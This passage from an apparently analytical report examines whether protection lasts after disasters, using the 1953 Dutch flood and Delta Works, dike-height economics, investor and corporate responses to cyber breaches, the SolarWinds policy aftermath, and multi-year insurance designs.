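Deepwater Horizon, Three Mile Island and Fukushima are famous partly because governments reacted strongly to them. A study of how rules weaken has to start with disasters that produced rules, and these may be unusual. DeLeo and colleagues cite school shootings in the United States as events that get enormous attention but don't often lead to new policy, because each side uses the attention to promote its own solution.

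Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoid this problem by including countries regardless of how they responded. They compare disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with later changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan both had unusually severe disasters, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none.

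The countries graded themselves on a five-point scale, and Japan may have had less room to improve. The grades also cover general policies, such as early warning and education, so one important new building rule might not change them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a severe disaster normally produces a spike in regulation.

Choosing famous cases can distort the estimate of decay in either direction. Historians remember Glass-Steagall because it lasted long, and critics of deregulation remember the 2018 banking law because a large bank later failed. Few people write about minor rules, whether inspectors have enforced them for 40 years or stopped after two. Romano's 25 laws have a similar bias because they come from a government list of the most important banking laws, drawn up long after most of them had passed.

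A fairer test would include every disaster above a certain size, even those that led to no rule. It would then track the text of the law, the number of inspectors, the penalties and the deadlines for several decades. Deadlines matter because legislators can keep a law but delay its effect, as California's did for hospitals.

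## Why did the Dutch response to the 1953 flood last?

The dams and barriers that the Netherlands built after the flood of 1953 are still standing, and the government has kept adding to them. The best explanation is that, while people still remembered the flood, the government passed a law committing it to a list of large structures. Legal safety standards, regular testing and today's dedicated fund came 40 years or more later. They may help maintain the protection now, but they can't explain why it lasted until they were introduced.

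### The flood and the warnings

On the night of January 31, 1953, a severe storm coincided with a spring tide, the especially high tide around a full or new moon, and the North Sea broke through the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands. At the Hook of Holland, the water reached 3.85 meters above the Dutch reference level (roughly mean sea level), compared with the previous record of 3.28 meters in 1894. The flood killed 1,835 people and forced more than 72,000 to leave their homes, according to the final report of the Delta Committee (1962), which the government appointed to prevent a repeat. The economic loss was about a tenth of the country's yearly output, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*.

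Johan van Veen, an engineer at Rijkswaterstaat, the national agency for water and public works, had concluded long before the flood that many dikes in the southwest were too low for a severe storm. His superiors ignored him, so he published his warnings in an engineering journal under the name "Dr. Cassandra", according to Watersnoodmuseum's *The history of the Delta Works*. In 1939 the government appointed a Storm Flood Committee that included van Veen. It calculated that engineers should plan for a water level of about 4 meters at the Hook of Holland by 2000, slightly higher than the sea reached in 1953.

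The government therefore had a good estimate of the danger but did not act in time. The German invasion of 1940 stopped any large project, and after the war rebuilding came first. Many people also assumed they were safe because the dikes stood half a meter above the highest known water level, as EBSCO notes. Two days before the flood, van Veen gave his superiors a plan to dam the inlets of the southwest, according to Design Museum Den Bosch's *Ominous advice regarding closing off Zeeland*.

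An earlier flood had led to action, but in a different part of the country. In January 1916 a storm flooded land around the Zuiderzee, a large inlet in the north. Two years later parliament voted to close off the inlet, and in 1932 engineers completed the 32-kilometer dam, the Afsluitdijk. In *How High is High Enough?*, a history based on government archives, Kruizinga and Lewis (2018) find that the alarm about flooding was short-lived. Debate soon turned to whether the new farmland behind the dam would be worth the cost. The dam went ahead anyway and still protects the area, but the southwest got nothing comparable. After 1916, the country had no serious flood for 37 years.

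### The Delta Works

The minister responsible for water set up the Delta Committee on February 18, 1953, less than three weeks after the flood. The committee had to choose between raising more than 1,000 kilometers of dikes by a meter or more and damming the sea arms, the wide inlets between the southwestern islands. The dams would total no more than 25 kilometers, and most of the old dikes would remain behind them as a second line of defense. The committee chose the dams within a year.

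In May 1953, before issuing its final report, the Delta Commission advised raising one island's dike and building a barrier in the Hollandse IJssel, a river near Rotterdam. The river's dikes had almost failed during the storm, and they protected the low-lying center of Holland, where about 4 million people lived and worked.

This speed was partly deliberate. The committee's chairman, August Maris, warned that memories of the flood would fade and taxpayers would become less willing to pay. According to Kruizinga and Lewis, the members agreed to leave their disagreements about method out of the reports for parliament and to sign those reports unanimously. This made the reports less candid, but it worked. When the lower house debated the bill for three days in October 1957, most members said they trusted the experts, and hardly anyone asked how the committee had chosen the height of the dams.

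The Delta Act became law on May 8, 1958. The act (Staatsblad, *Deltawet*, 1958) orders the closing of the sea arms and lists the islands that each dam must connect. The state had to build and pay for these dams. Local dike managers had to strengthen the remaining sea defenses, and the state could contribute. The act contains no numerical safety standard.

Engineers built the smaller works first and the hardest last, so they could gain experience along the way. The Hollandse IJssel barrier opened in October 1958, the first dam across a sea arm was complete in 1961, and the large sluices in the Haringvliet followed in 1971. Engineers had built part of a solid dam across the Eastern Scheldt, the widest inlet, when fishermen and environmentalists objected that it would destroy the tidal habitat, including the oyster and mussel beds. In the 1970s the government changed the design, and the last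 four kilometers now consist of a barrier with huge gates that normally stay open but close during storms. The barrier cost much more than a dam and was not ready until 1986.

The response was probably most at risk of decaying during this dispute. Two decades had passed since the flood, costs were rising, and opponents had organized. But they mostly objected to losing the tide, and with the gates the government could keep the tide without giving up the protection.

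The original plan also left the channel to Rotterdam open for ships, with higher dikes beside it. By the mid-1980s engineers had found that those dikes were still too low. Parliament added a barrier to the Delta Act 38 years after the flood, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 31 oktober 1991 tot wijziging van de Deltawet* (1991). The Maeslant barrier was ready in 1997 and completed the Delta Works.

### How high should a dike be?

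Until a few decades before the flood, Dutch engineers built dikes to withstand the highest flood yet observed at each place. David van Dantzig (1956) set out a different method for the Delta Committee in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*. His method weighs the cost of a higher dike against the losses it would prevent.

The first step is to estimate the chance of a flood. In 1939 the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder plotted 50 years of high tides at the Hook of Holland and found that the chance of a tide exceeding a given level falls exponentially as that level rises. If the sea has a yearly chance $p_0$ of overtopping the present dike, raising the dike by $X$ meters reduces that chance to $p_0 e^{-\alpha X}$. With a larger $\alpha$, each extra meter reduces the chance by a larger proportion.

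Suppose a flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth $V$. The expected loss each year is then $p_0 V e^{-\alpha X}$. To add up the losses of all future years, van Dantzig asks how much money the country would have to set aside today, earning interest at a rate $r$, to cover them. The answer is the yearly loss divided by $r$. Raising the dike costs a fixed sum $I_0$ plus $k$ per meter, so the total cost is:

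$C(X) = I_0 + kX + \frac{p_0 V e^{-\alpha X}}{r}$

A higher dike costs more to build but leaves less to lose. The total is lowest when the last bit of height costs exactly as much as it saves:

$k = \frac{\alpha p_0 V e^{-\alpha X}}{r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad X = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{\alpha p_0 V}{r k}\right)$

Van Dantzig's cautious figures start from a dike 4.25 meters high, with a 0.0038 chance of being overtopped each year, or about 1 in 260. $\alpha$ is 2.6, so each extra meter makes a flood about 13 times less likely. The property is worth 10 billion guilders, and each extra meter costs 42 million. For $r$ he uses 2%, which is the interest rate minus the growth of national wealth, because the losses from a flood grow as the country gets richer. The fraction in brackets then comes to about 118, and its logarithm is 4.77. Dividing by 2.6 gives an extra 1.83 meters, for a total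 height of 6.08 meters. The yearly chance of a flood falls to about 1 in 31,000.

He then allows for the sinking land, the rising sea and the settling of the dikes, which he estimates at up to a meter a century in total. He also doubles $V$ to account for lost lives and social disruption, which by itself raises the best height by about 27 centimeters. With both changes, the best height is 6.73 meters, but he thinks about 6 meters would be enough because he chose a pessimistic value for every uncertain quantity. He acknowledges that the doubling is arbitrary and writes that the authorities have to make that choice, since it cannot be made mathematically.

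The Delta Committee settled on a lower design level, 5 meters at the Hook of Holland, which it estimated the sea had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding in any year. The yearly chance of the sea reaching its 1953 level was about 1 in 300. For the southwestern islands, where there was less to lose, the committee accepted a yearly chance of about 1 in 4,000 that the sea would exceed the design level.

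*Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* traces the country's standards to van Dantzig's work, but archival records suggest that the 5-meter figure did not come from his formula. Kruizinga and Lewis found it in committee minutes from April 1953, six months before anyone asked him to work on the problem. His later analysis with Jacobus Kriens recommended 6 to 6.5 meters for the center of Holland and a yearly flood chance of 1 in 125,000. Most committee members seem to have doubted the scientific basis for 5 meters, but they thought taxpayers would accept the cost. They also had a reasonable technical objection to the higher figure, because a dike can briefly survive water slightly above its design level, whereas the formula assumes total destruction once that level is exceeded. The calculations did show that 4.5 meters would be too low to make economic sense.

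The formula is still useful for understanding decay because neither the best height nor the yearly chance of a flood at that height, $rk/(\alpha V)$, depends on how long ago the last flood was. The estimate of $\alpha$ uses the whole record of tides, as in full-information learning. An engineer who applied the method in 1952 would have reached almost the same answer as one who applied it in 1954, but in 1952 nobody had to act on it.

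### What kept the protection in place

Several features of Dutch flood protection could explain why it lasted, but they date from very different times.

| Possible explanation | In place since |
|---|---|
| Water boards with their own taxes | The Middle Ages |
| A large share of the country at risk | Centuries before 1953 |
| Dams and barriers of the Delta Works | 1958 to 1997 |
| Legal safety standards with regular tests | 1996 |
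| Today's Delta Fund | 2011 |

Water boards are regional authorities that manage dikes and drainage and levy their own taxes. Their funding doesn't compete with schools or hospitals in the national budget, which should protect it when attention fades. But the southwest already had water boards in 1953, and its dikes were weak. According to the Watersnoodmuseum, localities cooperated little, and each looked after only its own dikes. A secure income probably helps to maintain defenses that are already adequate, but it had not produced adequate ones in the southwest.

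Shared risk must have made it easier to win support for the Delta Act. About a third of the Netherlands lies below sea level and about two-thirds could flood, according to *1953 great flood*, so many taxpayers are paying for their own safety. The seat of government in The Hague is also at risk. But the risk was just as widely shared in the 1930s, when van Veen's superiors were ignoring him, so shared risk can't have been enough without a disaster.

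An explanation based on the structures fits the timing better. Kruizinga and Lewis conclude that public attention to flooding seemed to fade once construction began, yet the work continued. The same thing had happened with the Zuiderzee dam. In both cases a flood led within a few years to a law that committed the state to a particular structure, and the structure outlasted the public's interest. Legislators also have a strong reason to keep funding a dam until it is finished, because a dam that stops halfway across an inlet keeps out no water, whereas a household that drops its flood insurance after three years was still covered during that time.

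After river floods in 1993 and 1995, Parliament added the rules that the Delta Act lacked. In December 1993 the Meuse flooded towns in the southeast, and early in 1995 the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people, fearing that the river dikes would fail. The dikes held, but Parliament passed an emergency law that year to speed up work on them. In December it passed a general law on flood defenses, published as Staatsblad's *Wet op de waterkering* (1996).

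That law gave each dike ring, an area enclosed by dikes or high ground, its own safety standard. The standards ranged from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 in the densely populated west. Every five years, dike managers had to assess whether their defenses met the standard and report to the province. The province reported to the minister, who had to send the results to both houses of parliament, so parliament would learn of a weak dike even if nobody remembered a flood. The minister also had to update the assumed water levels every five years, and managers had to hold emergency drills.

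The 1995 evacuation was a near miss that led to more protection, unlike the harmless near misses in the experiments. People had seen real damage little more than a year earlier, and a quarter of a million of them had just had to leave home. Plans to strengthen the river dikes also already existed but lacked political support, because the work can damage old landscapes and had been disputed for years.

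Staatsblad's *Deltawet waterveiligheid en zoetwatervoorziening* (2011) created today's Delta Fund and gives climate change as the reason. No major Dutch flood had just occurred. The law also created a Delta Commissioner, who proposes a program of works every year that must cover the next six years in detail and the following 12 in outline. Unspent money stays in the fund, but parliament could still reduce the contributions it depends on, which come from ministry budgets. According to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the water boards pay half the cost of strengthening their main dikes through a joint account with the state.

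### Backlogs and the belief in safety

A dike can stay just as strong and still become inadequate as the value of what it protects grows. Kruizinga and Lewis report that in 2007 a government advisory council estimated that the real value of the western cities had grown at least sixfold since 1958. In van Dantzig's formula, a sixfold increase in $V$ raises the best dike height by about 70 centimeters. He had accounted for economic growth in the discount rate but kept the target chance of flooding the same after each round of work. Eijgenraam criticized this in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006), because the chance of flooding has to fall over time in a growing economy.

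The government has since tightened its standards. According to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, the yearly chance of dying in a flood should be at most 1 in 100,000 for people behind the main defenses, and the standard is stricter where a flood could kill many people or do great economic damage. All the main defenses must comply by 2050.

Progress is slow. According to the Deltaprogramma for 2026, the national program of works, 80% of people had the basic level of protection in 2020 and 83% will have it in 2030. To reach everyone by 2050, the share would have to grow almost three times as fast over the following 20 years. This shortfall differs from a lapsed insurance policy because much of it appeared when the government raised the standard. But people behind a dike that doesn't yet comply are still at greater risk than the government considers acceptable.

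In its answers to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the government attributed delays in dike projects to changing laws, planning procedures and design revisions. Delays are so common that the Delta Fund schedules more work each year than it has cash to pay for, according to a 2026 account of its spending in Officiële bekendmakingen. According to the same account, the ministry postponed renovating the old sluices in the Afsluitdijk because carrying out the work was too risky. But work on the Markermeer dike went faster than expected, and the state and water boards are putting in extra money to keep dike strengthening on pace. The delays look more like the ordinary difficulty of building large things in a crowded country than a sign that the Dutch have forgotten the flood.

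The original works were late too. The Delta Committee expected to spread their cost over 20 to 25 years, but the Eastern Scheldt barrier was ready only 28 years after the Delta Act.

Good dikes can also make people feel safer than they are. Before 1953, confidence in the dikes made it easier to put off repairs. Today's dikes are much better, but a yearly flood chance of 1 in 1,250 still means a chance of about 6% over an 80-year life, and 1 in 10,000 means 0.8%. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that a flood like the one in 1953 could happen again. Towns also keep growing behind the dikes, so a failure would do more damage than in 1953, and residents who have never seen a flood may be less prepared to leave. The Dutch system can function with little public concern as long as managers test the dikes and parliament pays for repairs. If either stopped, residents might not notice until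 the next severe storm.

### Britain after the same storm

The storm of 1953 also killed more than 300 people in Britain, mostly on the east coast of England. London largely escaped, but a flood in 1928 had drowned 14 people there. In 1954 an official committee under Lord Waverley wrote that a barrier across the Thames "should be urgently investigated", according to The Tidal Thames' *The Thames Barrier* (2019). Serious progress came only after the mathematician Hermann Bondi reviewed the question in 1967. According to the Environment & Society Portal, a later flood, in Hamburg in 1962, led to that review.

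| Step | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Committee recommends action | 1954, to dam the sea arms | 1954, to investigate a barrier |
| Law | 1958 | 1972 |
| Work starts on the first barrier | 1954 | 1975 |
| First barrier in use | 1958 | 1982 |
| Barrier protects the main port | 1997, Rotterdam | 1982, London |

The Thames Barrier was two years late and cost twice its budget, according to The Independent's *Whatever happened to?*. But the British government quickly set up something cheaper after the flood, the Storm Tide Warning Service, which Hall (2013) describes in *The North Sea Flood of 1953*.

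Several differences could explain why Britain acted more slowly. Relative to population, the flood killed nearly 30 times as many people in the Netherlands as in Britain. Most British voters lived nowhere near the Thames or the east coast, and the barrier would protect London, which the flood had just spared. Dutch engineers had also been studying closures for more than 15 years, so they could recommend works within months, while the British committee could only ask for an investigation. A comparison of two countries can't show which difference mattered most.

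Rotterdam, however, got its barrier 15 years later than London, as the last row of the table shows. Both countries hesitated to build across a busy shipping channel. The Dutch were much faster where they could simply close an inlet, and they raised Rotterdam's dikes while the city waited for its barrier.

Britain was slow to start, but its Thames Barrier has also lasted. Operators closed it 221 times against floods in its first 40 years, and officials are considering how to extend its life to the end of the century, according to IET's *As the Thames Barrier reaches 40 officials say it will need adaptations*.

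## How do companies and investors react to major cyber breaches, and for how long?

Most companies decide for themselves how much to spend on protecting their computer systems, with no equivalent of the Delta Act. Investors could push them to spend more by selling shares after a breach, but they usually react mildly. In most studies of breaches since 2000, share prices fall by about 1% or less in the first few days, and researchers disagree about whether the drop lasts. The companies respond more strongly. JPMorgan and Equifax were still spending heavily on security several years after their breaches, although JPMorgan's budget was already growing fast before its breach.

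### Measuring the reaction

A share price moves every day for reasons that have nothing to do with a breach. To separate these out, researchers first estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return is the part of the price change that this doesn't explain. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, calculate it as

$AR_{it} = R_{it} - \alpha_i - \beta_i R_{mt}$

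$R_{it}$ is the percentage change in company $i$'s share price on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the change in the whole market. $\beta_i$ measures how strongly the shares respond to the market, and $\alpha_i$ is their average change on days when the market doesn't move. Acquisti and colleagues estimate both from about 90 trading days that end eight days before the news, so the breach can't distort them.

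Suppose $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1.2, and the company announces a breach on day 0.

| Day | Market | Expected change in the shares | Actual change | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.5% | −0.1% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −1.9% | −0.7% |
| 1 | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| Total | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.2% | −1.0% |

The shares fell by 2.2%, but the market's movement accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that. The remaining 1.0% fall is the cumulative abnormal return, which would be a loss of $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. The window includes the day before the announcement in case the news leaked. The method works only if nothing else important happened to the company in those days, so Acquisti and colleagues excluded breaches close in time to a merger or an earnings forecast.

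### How much value do companies lose?

The early studies found the largest losses. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) studied 43 breaches reported in newspapers and found a clear fall in share prices only for the 11 in which someone had gained access to confidential data. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found that breached companies lost 2.1% of their market value over two days. Shares in companies that sell security products rose by about 1.4%, apparently because investors expected breaches to increase sales.

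Later studies cover more breaches and find smaller losses. Acquisti and colleagues include lost laptops and careless handling of data as well as hacking. In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) look only at attacks by outsiders and find a significant loss when the attackers get personal financial information. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues use news headlines to identify incidents at North American companies.

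| Study | Breaches | Days measured | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 11 exposing confidential data, 1995–2000 | 3 | −5.5% |
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | 66, 1996–2001 | 2 | −2.1% |
| Acquisti and colleagues | 79, 2000–2006 | 2 | −0.6% |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165, 2005–2017 | 3 | −0.8% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167, 2012–2022 | 3 | −0.7 to −0.9% |

The evidence that investors are getting used to breaches is weak, although the table could be read that way. Neither Acquisti and colleagues nor Maréchal and colleagues found a trend within their samples. An earlier study that Maréchal and colleagues cite found weaker reactions after September 2001. But Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007), in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*, found stronger reactions during the dot-com boom, when investors may have been unusually nervous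 about internet companies. Disclosure laws also brought many more breaches to light. Of the 79 breaches in Acquisti and colleagues' sample, 51 were in 2005, which they attribute to a California law that made companies report breaches.

### Do the losses last?

The share-price loss in Acquisti and colleagues' sample was statistically detectable for only two days, and after five days the average cumulative return was slightly positive. *Do security breaches matter?*, which covers 2005 to 2017, finds that shares tend to fall before the media report a breach and rise afterward, often by more than they had lost. ChoicePoint, a data broker that let criminals see more than 163,000 credit reports, lost 18% of its share value within weeks in 2005 but had regained it a year later.

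Studies that follow companies for a full year, however, find that they fall behind after a breach. Maréchal and colleagues cite one in which breached companies had done 3.5% worse after a year. Clare and Coggeshall (2026), in *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value*, compare companies hit by 176 American incidents from 2022 to 2024, each affecting at least 10,000 people, with the average company in a broad share index. The affected companies were almost level with the average on the first day, but trailed it by 0.8% after 51 trading days, 2.6% after 101 and 4.9% after 251, or about a year.

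A gap that opens this slowly is hard to attribute to the breach, because many other things affect a company over a year. Clare and Coggeshall find a similar gap when they compare banks with banks and health companies with health companies, so the mix of industries doesn't explain it. But they don't match companies by size or financial condition, and they give no margins of error. They also work for ISS, which sells cyber risk scores, so it has an interest in showing that breaches are expensive.

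Still, some financial damage takes time to appear. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that lost financial information in a cyberattack with similar companies in the same industry that had not been attacked. The attacked companies' credit ratings were about a third of a notch lower in the year of the attack and three-quarters of a notch lower two years later.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how investors react depend heavily on which breaches become public, and how. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Amir, Levi and Livne summarize their research on attacks from 2010 to 2015. When a company disclosed an attack itself, its shares lost 0.7% over the next month. When the company kept quiet and someone else discovered the attack, the loss was 3.6%. The concealed attacks were also more severe by two other measures, including the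 companies' own damage estimates, so the larger loss may not be only a punishment for concealment. Studies that rely on voluntary disclosure would then mostly measure the milder breaches, and no study can measure attacks that never become public.

Since 2023, American public companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examines 54 of these reports and finds that share prices fell by an average of 3.1% between the day before the report and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost an average of 7.5%, while larger ones gained 0.4%. These figures aren't adjusted for movements in the wider market, so they aren't comparable with the estimates in the table. The difference between small and large companies is more believable than the overall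 average, since a breach of a given size costs a small company a larger share of its value.

The familiar estimate that share prices fall by just under 1% may be less reliable than it looks. Attacked companies tend to be similar, so their shares move together, and share prices become more volatile around an incident. Both make chance falls look like reactions to the attack. Once Maréchal and colleagues correct for this, the average loss across all incidents is no longer statistically significant. Data breaches still stand out, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. The median loss is only $105 million, so a few very large companies dominate the average. Ford (2023) studied 45 British and European breaches and found only weak evidence of a loss.

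Journals may also prefer studies that find a loss. *Financial Crime and Punishment* pools 111 studies of how share prices react when companies are caught committing financial crimes, and estimates that the published losses are more than three times too large. The same factor may not apply to breaches, but studies of breaches use many of the same methods.

Studies also disagree about what investors are reacting to. Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, found an average loss of 0.23% in 152 incidents from 2000 to 2007, about the same as the direct costs, and no sign that losing customers' data hurt a company's reputation. Kamiya and colleagues instead found that direct costs left about 93% of the lost value unexplained in 21 attacks with known costs, and they attribute much of that to reputation. But they counted only attacks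 followed by a fall in the share price. Some of those falls were bound to be due to chance, and leaving out the rises that would have offset them inflates the estimated loss. I expect the true reputational loss to be a good deal smaller.

### What Target, JPMorgan and Equifax spent

Attackers stole card details from the American retailer Target during the 2013 Christmas season, along with personal information on 70 million customers. They used credentials stolen from a vendor, according to Fortune's *J.P. Morgan's $200 million problem* (2014). Kamiya and colleagues put the cost of upgrading Target's systems at $100 million. Much of this went on card readers and store cards that use chips, which are harder to counterfeit than magnetic stripes. Once installed, the readers didn't need a new decision each year to keep them. Target hasn't published a series of security budgets, so it's unclear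 what happened to the rest of its security spending.

In July 2014 JPMorgan discovered a breach that exposed contact details for 76 million households. That October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank's $250 million security budget would probably double within five years, Fortune (2014) reported. In a later filing, the bank brought the expected doubling forward to 2015, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase to double cybersecurity spending*. By the time of its 2018 letter to shareholders, it was spending about $600 million a year on security and had about 3,000 people working on it, according to SecurityWeek's *With $600 Million Cybersecurity Budget, JPMorgan Chief Endorses AI and Cloud*.

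The bank expected to spend more even before it found the breach, although the increase looks like a spike that never decayed. In February 2014, months before the discovery, Dimon told Fortune that he expected spending to grow by 20 to 40% a year. Henry (2014) reported that April that the bank was also raising its security staff from 600 to 1,000. The last column below shows what spending would have been if it had grown by 20% a year, the low end of Dimon's forecast.

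| Year | JPMorgan's security spending | $250 million growing by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $250 million | $250 million |
| 2015 | About $500 million (planned) | $300 million |
| 2016 | About $500 million (planned) | $360 million |
| 2018 | About $600 million | $518 million |

Planned spending in 2015 was $200 million above this path, and by 2018 the gap had shrunk to about $80 million. At 30% growth a year, the middle of the forecast, the gap would have closed by then. The breach may therefore have brought spending forward by a few years without changing the eventual budget. The same problem arises with the hypothetical flooded town, whose policy count stayed high while the dry towns caught up.

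Equifax, a credit bureau, lost personal data on about 147 million Americans in 2017. It says it invested more than $1.5 billion in security and technology from 2018 through 2020, and it later put the total cost of the program at about $3 billion. Equifax's *2025 Security Annual Report* describes the program as "principally complete". Most of the money seems to have paid for moving the company's systems to the cloud, which also had commercial benefits, so security's share is unclear. The spending was also not entirely voluntary, because Equifax had agreed in a 2019 legal settlement to spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years.

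All three companies suffered famous breaches and had good reason to advertise their response. Kamiya and colleagues studied more ordinary cases, measuring whether boards of directors explicitly monitored risk. Attacked companies were 16 percentage points more likely than similar companies to do so in the year of the attack and 29 points more likely two years later. This increase had already lasted longer than the increase in companies' cash holdings after nearby hurricanes. Maréchal and colleagues also cite a study of American cities and towns in which spending on information technology rose over the 24 months after a ransomware attack. Neither study runs long enough to detect a decline that begins in the fourth or fifth year.

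### Plans to invest after a breach

Each year, IBM surveys roughly 600 organizations that have recently had a breach. The share that planned to invest more in security as a result was 51% in 2023, 63% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. The fall in 2025 slightly more than reversed the rise in 2024, so 2024 may have been an unusual year.

The survey covers different organizations each year and records planned spending, so it can't show whether any of them kept spending. IBM sells security products and services, so it has a commercial interest in finding that half of breached organizations don't plan to invest more, though the finding may still be accurate. Some of those organizations may already have had adequate budgets, or no money to spare.

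Spending little can also make financial sense. Maréchal and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 12,000 cyber incidents in which the median cost was $170,000, about as much as a typical company's annual security budget. A few extremely expensive incidents raised the average to $6 million. A manager who has been through a typical breach may reasonably conclude that it was survivable, but still be badly prepared for a rare catastrophic one.

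### Learning from other companies

Investors treat a breach at one company as bad news for its competitors. Kamiya and colleagues find that other companies in the industry lose 0.4% of their stock value over three days and 0.9% over 11. It is much less clear whether those companies then improve their own security. After a 2023 attack on the Chinese bank ICBC, the founder of a security company predicted that large banks would race to improve their defenses, but security companies have a commercial interest in saying so.

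A company can learn from another's breach too late to protect itself, as Home Depot did. It began a project to encrypt card data in its stores in January 2014, just after Target disclosed its breach. Attackers got into Home Depot's network that April, also with a vendor's credentials, and stole details of 56 million cards. The encryption reached the last American stores in September, after the theft.

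It is also hard to tell from outside whether a company has bought lasting protection or something to show its shareholders. After an attack, companies in Kamiya and colleagues' sample were 14 percentage points more likely to have a board committee with "risk" in its name. Such a committee might force managers to fix old systems, or it might meet without changing anything. In IBM's surveys, breached organizations' most common spending plans include emergency drills and staff training, which need money every year.

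### The government's response to SolarWinds

In December 2020, the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company. The US government attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. About 18,000 customers received the updates, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

In May 2021, President Biden issued an executive order that required federal agencies to encrypt their data and to require more than a password for logging in. The order also called for security standards for the software agencies buy, and it created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and outside experts, to investigate major incidents much as federal investigators do after plane crashes.

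The order directed the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, but it never did. Its first report, in 2022, covered a flaw in widely used free software. In 2024, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft for an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials. In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

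The rules for software suppliers lasted a little longer. Suppliers had to certify that they followed secure practices until January 2026, when the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and left the decision to each agency. The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023, accusing it of misleading investors about its security. A judge threw out most of the case, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

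As with offshore drilling, the reversal followed a change of president. Fading memory is a poor explanation for it, because the phone company intrusions were in the news when the board lost its members. Protections that agencies had already built into their systems were harder to undo. For example, an agency that requires a security key to log in would have to do extra work to go back to passwords.

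### Why breaches resemble AI incidents more than floods do

Unlike homeowners, who can't make a flood less likely, companies largely choose how easy they are to break into. AI developers similarly choose how much to test a model and how closely to monitor it. Cybersecurity and AI also overlap directly, as in the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Part of the harm from a breach falls on people who had no say in that choice. Acquisti and colleagues call this a negative externality, a cost that a company imposes on others and has little reason to count. Suppose a breach would cost a company $10 million and its customers $40 million, and a $3 million security project would cut the chance of a breach by 10 percentage points. The project would save the company an expected $1 million, which is less than it costs. If the company also counted its customers' losses, the expected saving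 would be $5 million and the project would be worthwhile. Even a company that perfectly remembered a recent breach would turn the project down, unless customers, courts or regulators made it bear more of the cost.

Attackers also adapt to defenses, unlike floods. When one company improves its security, they can try its suppliers, as they did with Target. A security system can therefore become inadequate without anyone neglecting it, whereas a levee that was high enough last year is probably still high enough, so a company's protection may fall even if its spending stays steady. A year without a detected breach is also weaker evidence of safety than a year without a flood, since the SolarWinds hackers were inside their victims' networks for months before anyone noticed.

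## What keeps protection in place once memory fades?

Protection outlasts memory most reliably when nobody has to decide each year to keep it. Where disaster cover comes automatically with ordinary home insurance, around nine in ten homes or more have it, including many whose owners have never seen a flood. Multi-year policies look promising, but the evidence comes from experiments. Monuments and other reminders have a weaker record. Measures that make protection hard to drop can also make mistakes hard to fix, so it matters how a government reviews them later.

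### Multi-year policies

*Long-Term Property Insurance* (Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2010) proposed that the NFIP sell flood policies lasting 5, 10 or 20 years. Each policy would stay with the property, so a buyer would take it over at the same rate. This would address two causes of decay: owners drop their policies after a few dry years, and new owners often never buy one.

They explain the pricing with a two-year example. A disaster would do damage $D$ of 100. Its chance this year, $p_1$, is 20%. Next year's chance will turn out to be either low ($p_{2L}$, 10%) or high ($p_{2H}$, 30%), and experts think the low figure has a 40% chance ($a$) of being right. The fair premium for a two-year policy, paid each year, is

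$Z_{LT} = \frac{1}{2}\left[p_1 D + a\,p_{2L} D + (1-a)\,p_{2H} D\right]$

which comes to 21. Annual policies would cost 20 in the first year and either 10 or 30 in the second. If the risk turned out to be low, customers would leave for a cheaper annual policy, and the insurer would lose money. Jaffee and colleagues therefore add a cancellation fee of $Z_{LT} - p_{2L}D$, or 11, which cancels out the gain from switching.

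This fee protects the insurer's income, but it would do little to keep people insured. In the low-risk case, a household that has stopped worrying about floods could pay 11 to avoid a premium of 21. It would save 10, the same as it would save by dropping an annual policy. Keeping such households insured would require a higher fee or a cancellation process difficult enough to deter them.

A longer policy could also encourage people to strengthen their homes, because it would lock in the lower premium that the work earns them.

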